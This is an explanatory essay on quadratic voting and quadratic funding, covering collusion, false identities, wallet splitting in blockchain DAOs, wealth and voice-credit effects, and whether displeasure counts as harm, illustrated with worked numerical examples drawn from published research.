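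If people turned out only to affect the result, the distortion would run the other way. The gain from taking part in a quadratic vote rises with the square of the stake, so people with twice as much at stake would be about four times as likely to turn out. Those who did would also buy twice as many votes, so the group's total would rise with the cube of the stake. Kaplow and Kominers think this matters little in practice, because hardly anyone would turn out for that reason alone.

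Weyl had already found that voters who enjoy expressing their views could make quadratic voting safer. In the lopsided vote of 10,001 people with an average gain of $50, the supporters' lead was only about 20 votes. If everyone buys a thousandth of a vote per dollar at stake just for the satisfaction, the lead grows to 500 votes. Overturning it would cost $250,000, so no single opponent would try. Weyl estimates that the loss then shrinks much faster as the electorate grows. Voters who sufficiently overrate their chance of being decisive have a similar effect.

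The benefit disappears when opinion is evenly balanced. Some people enjoy expressing themselves more than others, which adds noise to the vote total that persists however large the electorate is. Weyl's formula implies a lasting loss of about 5 per cent, on a scale where a coin toss loses 50 per cent, if the strength of this motive has a standard deviation of half its mean. The loss would reach 10 per cent, the same as under majority rule when stakes follow a bell curve, only if the standard deviation were three quarters of the mean.

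Weyl assumes that voters get more satisfaction from each vote the more they have at stake, and that the strength of this motive is unrelated to which side they are on. Kaplow and Kominers doubt both assumptions. If every voter spent a dollar on votes, this would deter extremists at least as well, but it would bring back majority rule. The experiments suggest a middle position, in which people with more at stake buy more votes, but not as many more as their stakes warrant. None of the experiments tested a large electorate with real money, which is where the two accounts differ most.

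### Uses by legislators and funders

In 2018, Lalley and Weyl advised against using quadratic voting in politics or corporate governance until it had been tested further on a smaller scale. Organisations have mostly used it with credits, to set priorities.

Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives began using quadratic voting in 2019 as an internal poll to rank bills competing for the same limited money. The poll shows which bills members support strongly enough to give up influence over others. It can't show whether quadratic voting ranks the bills better than another method unless members also vote by that method.

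After a vote in New York City, 80 per cent of participants said they were satisfied with the process, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City*. About 18 per cent did not spend their whole budget, despite a video, a written guide and a pop-up reminder. RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes quadratic voting and helped to run this vote, suggests that some may not have understood the interface. Others may have had too few credits left for another vote.

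Optimism, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, distributed the largest sums. It pays projects for useful work they have already done. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rules changed over four rounds that together paid out more than $100 million. In each round, a small group of trusted members divided the money. In the first, each project's share depended on the sum of the square roots of the tokens that members gave it. The second used the total number of tokens, and the third and fourth used versions of the median.

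When votes divide a fund instead of choosing a winner, the square root gives more influence to members who spread their tokens. Suppose two members have 100 tokens each. One gives them all to a single project, which gets 10 votes. The other gives 25 to each of four projects, which get 5 votes each. The first project receives a third of the money, although half the members gave it all their tokens. Under the second round's rule it would receive half. Briman and colleagues list this failure of proportionality among the first rule's defects, and they also show that members could gain by misreporting their preferences. In the actual rounds, members judged how useful other people's work had been and divided money that was not their own, so these rounds could not test whether people pay for the harm their votes do.

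## Collusion and false identities

In Optimism's first round, a member who gave all 100 of their tokens to one project gave it 10 votes. Two members with different favourites could get more votes for both projects by trading. If each gives 50 tokens to their own favourite and 50 to the other's, each project gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1 votes. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, prove that this gain, a factor of √2, is the most that two such members can achieve. In an example from Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, three voters with different favourites have three coins each. If each voter spends all three coins on their own favourite, it gets √3, or about 1.7 votes. If each instead puts one coin on every favourite,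 all three favourites get 3 votes.

Voters gain by trading votes because each further vote a person casts for a project costs more than the last. A voter's tenth vote costs 19 tokens, while someone else's first vote for the same project costs 1. At a flat price, they would gain nothing by trading. The case for quadratic voting therefore depends on each person acting alone and under one name.

### What a group or a false name can gain

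Suppose *k* people on the same side each have *u* at stake, and one more vote has a chance *p* of deciding the result. Acting alone, each buys *pu*/2 votes. If they agree to count one another's gains, a vote is worth *k* times as much to them, so each buys *kpu*/2. Together they cast *k* times as many votes as they would separately and pay *k*² times as much.

In Posner and Weyl's example, the project passed by 80 votes to 60, and each of the ten people like Bruce bought 4 votes against it. If three of them collude and buy 12 votes each, the opposition wins by 84 to 80. Each of the three pays 144 to avoid a loss of 800, and the thirty people together miss out on a gain of 4,000.

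Using false names doesn't change a person's stake, but the price of an additional vote starts low again under each name. Someone who pays in money buys *pu*/2 votes through each of *n* accounts, and so gets *n* times the votes at *n* times the cost. With three accounts, a single Bruce would cast 12 votes for 48 instead of the 144 they would cost under his own name.

With a fixed budget of *B* credits, the same person puts *B*/*n* into each account and casts

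*n*√(*B*/*n*) = √(*nB*)

votes, which is √*n* times as many as from one account. So 100 credits buy 10 votes from one account and 20 from four. If the organisers give every new account its own 100 credits, the four accounts cast 40.

In quadratic funding, a donor can profit by splitting a gift among false accounts. A gift of 100 from one account brings a project 100, but ten accounts giving 10 each bring it (10√10)², or 1,000, of which the sponsor pays 900. If the donor owns the project, the 900 is profit. According to *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, two real people can also profit by colluding. If each gives *M* to a fake project and they share the proceeds, the project receives 4*M*, of which 2*M* is subsidy, so they double their money however large *M* is. If the sponsor pays only a fraction of the subsidy, the pair's rate of profit falls, but they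 can make up for that by giving more.

### Two colluders under the Clarke tax

The Clarke tax is more vulnerable to collusion. Suppose the courtyard light is worth 70 to Dana and 20 to Eli, as before, but Faye would now pay 160 to avoid it. The light should not go in. If Dana and Eli each report 200, it goes in with a total of 240. Neither of them is pivotal, because removing just one of their reports would still leave a total of 40 in favour. They therefore pay nothing, and neither has any reason to break the agreement. Faye could stop them only by reporting a loss of more than 400, and she would then owe a tax of 400 to avoid a loss of 160. One person with two accounts could do the same as Dana and Eli.

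Weyl shows that the expected externality mechanism has almost the same weakness when one side is far ahead. Suppose 10,001 voters would gain about $500,000 in total from a proposal, and two opponents each report a loss of $333,000. Either report alone would almost certainly change nothing, so the charge for each is close to zero, but together they defeat the proposal. A cap on reports would help, but it would either stop people whose stakes really are that large from reporting them in full or let a slightly larger group get round it.

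Under quadratic voting, colluders have to pay for every vote they cast, whether or not it matters.

### How large a coalition has to be

If nobody expects a coalition, that payment deters almost every individual but hardly any groups. In the lopsided vote of 10,001 people, the supporters led by about 20 votes, and overturning the lead cost a lone opponent $400. Two opponents could do it by buying 10 votes each, at $100 per person, and ten could do it by buying 2 votes each, at $4 per person.

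Weyl estimated how many colluders it would take to do serious damage in a vote the size of California's on Proposition 8. He assumed the worst case, in which the colluders are the people with the most at stake on one side. He also assumed that the largest stakes are very large, as the largest US incomes are.

| What the colluders and other voters do | Colluders needed |
|---|---|
| Colluders keep their promises, and nobody else suspects | 3 to 7 |
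| Colluders buy only what suits each of them, and nobody else suspects | nearly 100 |
| Other voters expect the coalition | roughly 1,000 |

These figures are heuristic. Weyl approximated the equilibrium instead of deriving it, and says he is at least 90 per cent confident that he could prove the claims behind them. In the abstract of the published version, he says that the analysis relies on conjectures that others have proved only in similar settings. He also concedes that a limit of 3 to 7 people is hardly better than that of a Clarke tax, which two people can defeat. A larger electorate offers little extra safety. In an evenly balanced vote, the number of colluders needed grows only with the tenth root of the population, so raising it tenfold takes ten billion times as many voters.

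His case for quadratic voting therefore rests on the other two rows. Coalition members are tempted to break their promises, and Weyl calculates that the gain from doing so rises with the square of the difference between the votes a member promised and the votes he would buy alone. If Bruce promises 12 votes but buys 4, he saves 128 and gives up only 64 in expected benefit. His net gain of 64 equals what the agreement was worth to him. If the ballot is secret, the other two can't tell that he cheated. Weyl suggests making collusion illegal and rewarding whistle-blowers to increase the temptation further.

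Colluders are much less tempted to break their agreement when one side is ahead. Suppose the leading side is 20 votes ahead and two opponents would each lose $300 if it won. Once one of them has bought 10 votes, the other can buy the remaining 10 for $100 and avoid the $300 loss, so neither gains by breaking the agreement. Small groups suffice when nobody's stake can be very large. Otherwise the lead has to be big enough to deter people with enormous stakes, and most members of a coalition have too little at stake to pay for their share of overturning it, so the estimated size of the coalition needed rises to nearly 100.

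If other voters think a coalition is likely, they expect a closer result and may buy more votes, which makes the lead more expensive to overturn. Weyl compares this to a cartel whose high prices attract new competitors. In his Proposition 8 example, an expected coalition of the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage raises the loss from 0.058 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Weyl thinks the threat of collusion might improve decisions, because it leads ordinary voters to buy enough votes to deter lone extremists.

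This response requires people to estimate the chance of a hidden coalition and adjust their tiny purchases accordingly. The evidence on how people vote gives little reason to expect that. Voters who buy votes for the satisfaction of it offer some protection without calculating anything. But 25 opponents with $400 each at stake could just afford to overturn even the 500-vote lead that such voters produced, by buying 20 votes each.

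Weyl also argues that the authorities would notice a coalition of a thousand. That may be true of a secret one, but a party, a union or a church can organise many thousands of people openly. In *Quadratic voting and collusion*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant argues that such alliances are not collusion, since the Teamsters' union hid nothing and broke no law when it joined forces with the American civil rights movement. The distinction matters for deciding whom to punish, but people who count one another's gains still buy more votes than their own stakes warrant, however openly they do it.

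Weyl estimates that the Californian with the most at stake would need one to two dozen false identities to do real damage if nobody expected the fraud, and hundreds of thousands if others partly expected it. He doubts that anyone could do this undetected, but in some places nobody checks for false identities.

### Splitting a balance across wallets

Anyone can open a blockchain wallet, or account, without giving a name. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) make decisions on a blockchain by letting token holders vote. Most count one vote per token, which leaves a few large holders in control, so some designers have proposed giving each wallet votes equal to the square root of its balance. Supporters argued that transaction fees and minimum balances would make it too expensive to split a balance across wallets to gain votes.

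Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, tested this argument for every rule that bases a wallet's votes on its balance alone. Suppose an attacker has *A* tokens after any set-up cost, and each wallet costs *c* tokens in fees. A wallet that holds *x* tokens uses up *x* + *c* and casts *f*(*x*) votes. If the attacker spreads the tokens evenly, which is best when each extra token in a wallet adds fewer votes than the last, the total is

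*A* × *f*(*x*)/(*x* + *c*)

The attacker picks the permitted balance *x* that maximizes the fraction. Let κ be this maximum. Bennett and colleagues prove that the attacker can never cast more than κ*A* votes, and that the ratio of the attacker's votes to κ*A* approaches 1 as *A* grows. Fees and minimum balances affect κ, but *A* does not, so someone with twice as many tokens gets about twice as many votes, as under one-token-one-vote. A weaker result holds for rules of any shape. If some balance earns a vote, an attacker's votes grow at least in proportion to their tokens.

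With the square-root rule, the best balance equals the fee *c*, and κ is 1/(2√*c*). If a wallet costs 1 token, someone with 10,000 tokens can open 5,000 wallets holding 1 token each and cast 5,000 votes, compared with about 100 from a single wallet. Quadrupling the fee only halves the votes, to 2,500. With a fee of 1 and a minimum balance of 99, the holder can still open 100 wallets and cast about 995 votes.

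Bennett and colleagues then recounted the ten most recent votes completed as of April 2026 in each of five DAOs. They calculated how much money an attacker would have needed to match all the votes cast, using market prices for tokens and actual transaction fees.

| DAO | One token, one vote | Square root of balance | Fourth root of balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | $149 |
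| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | $1,300 |

On Uniswap, the same $74,900 in one wallet would buy 0.38 per cent of the votes needed. The fourth root is far cheaper to attack because it discounts the votes of honest large holders more heavily, even though it looks tougher on the rich.

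The recount assumes that everyone else keeps their tokens in one wallet and that turnout stays the same. Under a square-root rule, other large holders would have the same reason to split, and if they all did, the attacker would again need a fortune. More people might also vote if they could see the attack coming. The theorem does not depend on either assumption, and it contradicts the claim by Kovalchuk and colleagues that splitting does not work against a rule that counts the square root of a voter's whole balance on every proposal the voter supports. Under that rule, 100 tokens split equally among four wallets would cast 20 votes on each proposal, instead of 10 from one wallet.

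### Remedies and their costs

A fee that rose with the number of wallets a person owned would make splitting unprofitable, but charging it requires knowing which wallets belong to whom. Refundable deposits only tie up an attacker's money temporarily. Giving more weight to tokens held for a long time stops only attackers who don't plan ahead.

When people pay money for votes, a flat fee per account can deter those with small stakes from opening extra accounts. An extra account is worth (*pu*/2)² to its owner. In the evenly balanced electorate of 10,001, that is about 20 cents for someone with $100 at stake and about $20 for someone with $1,000. A one-dollar fee would deter the first person but not the second. If everyone also had to pay it on their first account, people with $100 at stake would have no financial reason to vote.

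Identity checks target false identities directly. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting* suggests light checks by email, phone or government ID. Systems for anonymous online groups use biometric scans, maps of who knows whom, or collections of online credentials. Bennett and colleagues list three drawbacks: people give up privacy, those who can't or won't enrol lose their vote, and attackers can buy credentials from people who have them. The checks work only if buying enough credentials costs more than winning the vote is worth. Bennett and colleagues therefore prefer to combine safeguards, for example by requiring a proposal to pass both a square-root vote and an ordinary token vote. An attacker would then need enough tokens to win the ordinary vote, but so would anyone who wanted to overrule the large holders, who would regain the veto that the square root was meant to weaken.

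Identity checks do not stop real people from selling or trading their votes. *Quadratic voting and collusion* quotes Buterin's answer, a secret ballot that prevents voters from proving how they voted but still lets the public verify the result. A buyer then has to trust the seller. Kovalchuk and colleagues add that the running totals must stay secret, because the last person to vote could otherwise use them to decide where to spend. They also describe a version that gives each person votes equal to the square root of their whole balance, which they can divide among the questions. Trading votes gains nothing under that rule, but each vote costs the same, so people do best to put all their votes on one question, as in the older point schemes.

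Secrecy can't stop people from coordinating if they already care about one another and so need no promises, and quadratic funding overpays the projects they support. Discounting the subsidy for similar contributors addresses this. *Pairwise coordination subsidies* proposes doing so for pairs of people who often support the same projects. A commenter on the post objected that people who always support climate projects because they care about climate change would gradually lose influence without coordinating. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight Gitcoin volunteers, one of whom made the same objection to Gitcoin's discount. Four feared that the discount gave people less reason to take part, while two thought it encouraged people to look beyond a single project.

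The discounts also vary in how well they work. In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) found that two earlier proposals, including the pairwise one, failed their test of resistance to collusion. A third sometimes took a person's contribution without adding anything to the project's funding. One of their own designs passed several versions of the test. In their later study of Gitcoin, Miller and colleagues report that the first version of the rule they built for it had better mathematical properties than its replacement but did not work in practice.

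For small groups of trusted voters, Yu and colleagues suggest changing the members often. Someone who gives half their tokens to another member's favourite does so partly in the hope of future favours, and is less likely to do it if that member will soon leave. In Yu and colleagues' 10,000 simulated rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects, a pair of voters trading support barely changed how the square-root rule divided the money. Attackers changed the division more under rules based on the mean or the median, but they used different tactics there, so the comparison is weak evidence about which rule is safest. Rotation also has a drawback, because judging specialised software takes expertise that few people may have.

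## Wealth, credits and what willingness to pay measures

Suppose identity checks work, nobody trades votes, and everyone buys votes in proportion to what they would pay to get their way. Quadratic voting then picks the side that would pay more in total. That side may still have less to gain, because rich people can spare more money than poor people who care just as much, and because people can be wrong about how a decision will affect them.

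### Equal concern, unequal votes

Let *g* be what a person gains from winning, measured in wellbeing, and let λ be the wellbeing that one more dollar brings them. They would pay up to *g*/λ dollars to win, so the buying rule becomes

*v* = *pg*/(2λ)

A dollar usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so the rich person has a lower λ and buys more votes for the same level of concern.

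Suppose Rita has $500,000 and Paul has $50,000. Economists often assume that losing 1 per cent of one's wealth hurts about equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, Rita and Paul care equally if she would pay $5,000 to win and he would pay $500. If one more vote has a 1 per cent chance of deciding the result, Rita buys 25 votes for $625 and Paul buys 2.5 for $6.25.

If ten people like Rita vote against ninety like Paul, Rita's side wins by 250 votes to 225, although Paul's side has nine times as much wellbeing at stake. The table shows the result if the poor voters care less or more than this.

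| How much each poor voter cares, relative to each rich one | Side with more at stake | Majority rule picks | Quadratic voting picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 times | rich | poor (wrong) | rich |
| 0.5 times | poor | poor | rich (wrong) |
| The same | poor | poor | rich (wrong) |
| Twice | poor | poor | poor |

Quadratic voting makes the wrong choice whenever a poor voter cares between about 0.11 and 1.11 times as much as a rich one. Below that range, majority rule makes the wrong choice. Differences in wealth do not cause this error if opinion divides in the same way among rich and poor, because the rich, who still cast ten times as many votes each, on balance favour the same side as the poor.

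So the objection applies to questions that divide people by wealth. Posner and Weyl think the rich are often on both sides, as they are on climate change, but they also cite a study that found the wealthiest Americans tend to agree with one another on any given issue.

### Refunds and the record of majority rule

Posner and Weyl reply that the rich have to pay for their influence, and that their payments go to everyone else as refunds. In effect, a poor person gains influence over public decisions that they can sell to buy food or clothing. Someone who doesn't care about the question benefits from this, but Paul pays $6.25, receives a refund of about $68 and loses something worth $500 to him. In a larger group, the refund shrinks with the square of the chance that a vote is decisive. If that chance were one in a thousand, he would be left with 62 cents.

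The rising price restrains a lone rich person. In Posner and Weyl's example, half of the fortune of Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, would buy 50,000 votes, less than 0.2 per cent of those cast in an Italian general election if everyone else buys about one vote. But if 25 million people each bought 0.005 votes, the number per person that Kaplow and Kominers calculated for a large election, they would cast only 125,000 votes in total. The price also does little to restrain a rich group whose members each buy a few votes, as Rita's group did.

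Another fear is that the rich would vote themselves the money of the poor. Posner and Weyl imagine a law that takes $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gives $50 to everyone in the top 1 per cent. Each winner would spend at most $49, which buys 7 votes, while the fifty losers for each winner could buy 25 votes by spending 25 cents each. Under the buying rule, however, each winner buys 25*p* votes and each loser buys *p*/2, so the two sides tie, and any cost of collecting the money tips the vote against the law. But a tax on the rich to help the poor also ties, because quadratic voting counts a dollar equally whoever gains or loses it, even though it does more good for a poor person than for a rich one.

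Posner and Weyl expect voters to support some redistribution anyway, out of concern for the poor or as insurance against illness and job loss. The insurance motive is weaker for people who already know that they are secure. If everyone knew their fate in advance, they say, quadratic voting would end redistributive taxes. They think the real world lies between that case and one where nobody knows, and that voters would choose a plan close to the one they would choose if nobody knew. But people born poor have already suffered the bad luck that such insurance would cover, and people born rich have no insurance motive to compensate them for it.

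Posner and Weyl's best argument is that majority rule doesn't reliably help the poor either. The richest 51 per cent can form a majority as easily as the poorest 51 per cent, and in many developing countries state benefits go mainly to a middle class with formal jobs. The wealthy also buy influence through lobbying and campaign donations. Quadratic voting might therefore reduce the power of money compared with current politics, though they don't estimate the effect.

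Some philosophers object instead that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence major public decisions, whichever rule gives better results. If everyone had the same wealth, quadratic voting would meet this standard, because anyone could match a neighbour's votes by making the same sacrifice. When wealth is unequal, the same votes require a larger sacrifice from Paul than from Rita. Majority rule can leave a minority on the losing side for decades, but the rule itself does not favour the rich. A large enough gain in the quality of decisions might still outweigh the loss of equality under quadratic voting.

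Posner and Weyl suggest a version in which the price is a share of the voter's income. If Rita's votes cost ten times as much as Paul's, they each buy 2.5 votes and his side wins 225 to 25. This works perfectly only if the value of a dollar to a person falls in exact proportion as their wealth rises. The organisers cannot learn from any vote whether it does, so they would have to make a moral judgement about how much a dollar matters to each person and build it into the prices.

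### When money also buys persuasion

People can also spend money on changing other people's votes. A donor who spends $10,000 on votes gets 100, and the last dollar adds only 0.005 votes. If each dollar of campaigning brings in 0.02 votes from other people, the donor does better to buy 25 votes for $625 and spend the other $9,375 on campaigning, which brings in 187.5 more votes. Someone with $100 to spend buys 10 votes and has no reason to campaign, because their last dollar still buys 0.05 votes. Campaigning thus lets the donor avoid the rising price of extra votes without any secret agreement.

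Some economists conclude that quadratic voting would strengthen wealthy and well-organised interests. An organisation can also get its members to buy more votes by telling them the result will be close, whereas under majority rule each member has only one vote.

Posner and Weyl expect the opposite. Under majority rule, campaigns spend their money on voters who hardly care, because they are cheap to win over and each has a full vote. Under quadratic voting, these voters buy almost no votes, so campaigns would have to address people with more at stake, who may listen more carefully to arguments. The disagreement is about how many votes a dollar of campaigning would bring in, which neither side has measured.

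### What a credit is worth

Voice credits take money out of the vote by giving everyone the same budget. Casella and Sanchez work out how a person would spend it if one more vote had the same chance of being decisive on every question. With *B* credits and stakes of *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₖ, the number of votes to cast on question 1 is

*v*₁ = √*B* × *u*₁/√(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + … + *u*ₖ²)

This is the earlier buying rule, *v*₁ = *pu*₁/(2λ), except that λ is now the value to the person of one more credit. Someone with a lot at stake across the whole ballot has many good uses for a credit, so their λ is high and they buy fewer votes per dollar at stake. The side with the larger sum of *u*/λ wins, even if the other side has the larger sum of *u*.

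Suppose three people have 100 credits each and vote on a library and a road. One more vote has a one in a hundred chance of changing the outcome.

| | Stake in the library | Stake in the road | Votes on the library | Votes on the road | Worth of one more credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | +$100 | 0 | 10 for | 0 | 5 cents |
| Owen | −$60 | −$80 | 6 against | 8 against | 5 cents |
| Pia | −$6 | −$8 | 6 against | 8 against | 0.5 cents |

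The library loses by 12 votes to 10, although it would bring the group a net gain of $34. A credit is worth a tenth as much to Pia as to the others, so her $6 counts as much as Owen's $60.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why Pia's figures are small. If she is poor and cares as much as Owen does, the extra weight corrects for her lack of money, and the library should lose. If she is well off and hardly cares, the weight is undeserved. Credits treat both cases alike. Casella and Sanchez note that the outcome maximises total value if people have similar amounts at stake overall, which is more likely when there are many questions. The outcome also maximises total value by definition if one decides, on moral grounds, that each person's concerns should add up to the same amount.

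The result also depends on what else is on the ballot. Suppose the organisers add a proposal to put a rubbish dump next to Owen's house, which he would pay $240 to prevent. He now spreads his credits over three questions, and his votes against the library fall from 6 to 2.3. The library passes by 10 votes to 8.3, although nobody has changed their mind about it. If people paid in money, the dump would have no effect on the library vote. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore weaken opponents of one proposal by adding another that threatens something they care about more.

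### One election with a fixed budget

Spending credits shows how much someone cares only if they have another use for the credits. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) analyses a single election with several options. Each voter casts a whole number of votes for or against any of the options, and the squares of those numbers may add up to no more than the voter's budget. The option with the most net votes wins. Leftover credits are worth nothing, so payments and refunds do not affect a voter's wellbeing, and voters lose nothing by spending their whole budget.

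If there are only two options, giving everyone the same fixed budget of credits brings back majority rule. Voters do best to use as much of their budget as they can, however much they care, so they all cast the same number of votes. Georgescu and colleagues nevertheless claim that the fixed budget protects minorities from an indifferent majority. In their proof, two voters cast one vote each for one option, and a third wins by casting three votes for the other. The third voter must have at least nine credits, so with equal budgets the other two have each left at least eight unspent. If they also cast three votes each, they would win by 6 to 3.

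They also argue that the efficiency results for payment in money carry over to credits in large groups, because each person's payment shrinks as the group grows, so any budget is eventually big enough. This doesn't follow. The payments shrink because people prefer to keep their money for other things, and these credits have no other use.

With three or more options, voters face a trade-off between supporting their favourite and blocking the option they like least, so the way they split a fixed budget can reveal something about how strongly they feel. But Georgescu and colleagues prove that a voter can sometimes gain by giving more votes to another option than to their favourite.

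If people could save credits for later elections, as Posner and Weyl suggest, leftover credits would have value, but voters would have to guess what future ballots will contain. Credits may still be the most realistic form of quadratic voting for public elections. In *Quadratic Election Law*, Posner and Stephanopoulos (2016) call quadratic voting an awkward fit with American law and tradition, and look for modified versions that could overcome the legal barriers, including one that uses voice credits.

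### Voters who misjudge the effects

Both money and credits measure what people believe is at stake. Suppose ten neighbours each think the fumes from a new plant will cost them $10, when the true cost is $100 each, and the owner would gain $500. If everyone buys votes in proportion to what they think they stand to gain or lose, the owner casts five times as many votes as all the neighbours together, and the plant goes ahead, although it does $1,000 of harm. If the neighbours knew the true cost, they would outvote the owner by two to one. A Clarke tax would charge the owner only $100, because it also relies on what the neighbours report.

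Voters have little reason to research a proposal's effects. In the evenly balanced electorate of 10,001, a person with $100 at stake could expect to gain about 20 cents by buying votes, too little to justify an evening's reading. Majority rule has the same weakness, but quadratic voting lets people who are unsure of an effect buy fewer votes. In a large group, unrelated mistakes also mostly cancel out.

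Posner and Weyl say they know of no evidence that voters' irrationality is linked to how much they gain from a decision, but they mainly mean people who overrate their influence or vote out of duty. Mistakes about a policy's effects seem more likely to favour one side. The plant's owner knows what it will earn, while the neighbours have to guess the effects of a gas they cannot see.

Forecasts can partly fill this gap. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, design a two-stage mechanism for a group whose choice also affects outsiders, such as shareholders whose project would emit carbon. In the first stage, members bet on how much each option would help or harm the outsiders. In the second, they buy votes under the quadratic transfers mechanism of Eguia and colleagues, alongside simulated voters that represent the outsiders and vote according to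 the forecasts. After carrying out the winning option, the group measures the effects and pays the members whose forecasts were accurate.

A member might vote for an option just to collect on a bet about it. The mechanism prevents this by dividing the payoff from each forecast by the chance that its option wins. If an option has a 20 per cent chance, the payoff from an accurate forecast about it is multiplied by five if the option wins, so the average reward stays the same however people vote. This works because the lottery in the quadratic transfers mechanism gives every option some chance of winning. If the betting stage is large enough, false forecasts cost too much to be worthwhile.

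For two options, Monroe and Waggoner prove that the shortfall from the best possible result shrinks at least as fast as *T*^(−2/5), where *T* is the total value at stake divided by the largest stake of any one member. If *T* rises a thousandfold, the limit on the shortfall falls about sixteenfold. The proof assumes that members know what each option is worth to themselves, so it does not cover the neighbours who misjudge the fumes. Someone also has to measure the effect on outsiders afterwards and put a price on it, but only for the option the group chose.

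### Whether displeasure counts as harm

Voters may know exactly what they would pay to satisfy a preference that should not count. In California's Proposition 8 vote, some supporters of the ban on same-sex marriage would have paid to stop other people from marrying. Quadratic voting counts their displeasure at those marriages as a loss like any other. Couples who want to marry then have to buy enough votes to outweigh it, and on average they pay for the harm their marriages supposedly cause.

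Posner and Weyl use this vote to show how a minority would benefit. They estimate that gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender Californians would together have paid $57 billion to defeat the ban. That figure is too high, because it applies the share of households that were same-sex couples to the state's whole population of 38 million, but their argument does not depend on it. Suppose the ban's supporters outnumber its other opponents by 8 per cent of the population and would pay $6,000 each, while the 4 per cent whom the ban affects directly would pay $20,000 each. If one more vote has a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome, each supporter buys 3 votes and each affected person buys 10. For every hundred Californians, the affected people then cast 40 votes against the ban, and the 8 extra supporters cast 24 for it.

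The same calculation supports the objection. If the supporters felt twice as strongly, they would buy 6 votes each, and the ban would pass by 48 votes to 40. The couples' claim to marry would then depend on how much their neighbours disapproved. Coase's point that harm runs in both directions does not answer the objection, because it treats the couples and the people they upset as two parties with competing losses, while many people would say that disapproval gives the neighbours no claim at all.

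Posner and Weyl reply that this gets the order backwards, because a right protects people only if it has enough political or institutional support. They argue that judges mostly protect groups that belonged to the coalition that appointed them. Minorities do better under quadratic voting than under majority rule, because people usually care more about their own lives than about other people's. This is a good reason to expect fewer bans, but it does not explain why the couples should owe anything. Posner and Weyl also accept that courts would still have to enforce the rules, and that quadratic voting would have been useless to Black Americans who were barred from voting in the segregated South. If courts or a constitution keep some questions off the ballot, someone has to decide which losses count before anyone buys a vote.

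### Weyl's criticism of his own approach

Weyl later criticised a different part of the argument, the assumption that people care only about the result and their own money. He and Posner had promoted quadratic voting in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, Weyl (2020) writes that the book set out to improve how people create things together but used a theory that treats them as isolated individuals.

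In his example, four bidders compete for a work of art at auction. Two share an office, the third is a public gallery to which both of them donate, and the fourth is a foreign government that wants the work returned to its country. The colleagues care little which of them wins, because either would hang the work in the office, and they would be glad if the gallery got it cheaply. An auction that treats the bidders as strangers to one another is unfair to the foreign government, although the rules are the same for all four.

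Voting has the same problem. If two partners each spend 100 credits on the same side, they cast 20 votes in total, but one person spending all 200 credits would cast only about 14. Weyl thinks the right answer for partners is almost always "somewhere in between", and the same goes for co-workers and members of a religion. He sees much of what designers call collusion as the ordinary cooperation that quadratic voting was supposed to encourage. He still supports experiments with quadratic voting and says he knows of no large-scale harm from its use, but he wants the next designs to account for how people are connected.

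Miller and colleagues show one way to give more weight to support from different groups in quadratic voting. Under the ordinary rule, a proposal's vote total equals the square root of the funding it would receive if the same credits were donated under quadratic funding. Their rule instead takes the square root of the funding under a formula that discounts support from within the same group. The organisers then need to know who belongs to which group, and members of a tight-knit group have a reason to hide their membership.
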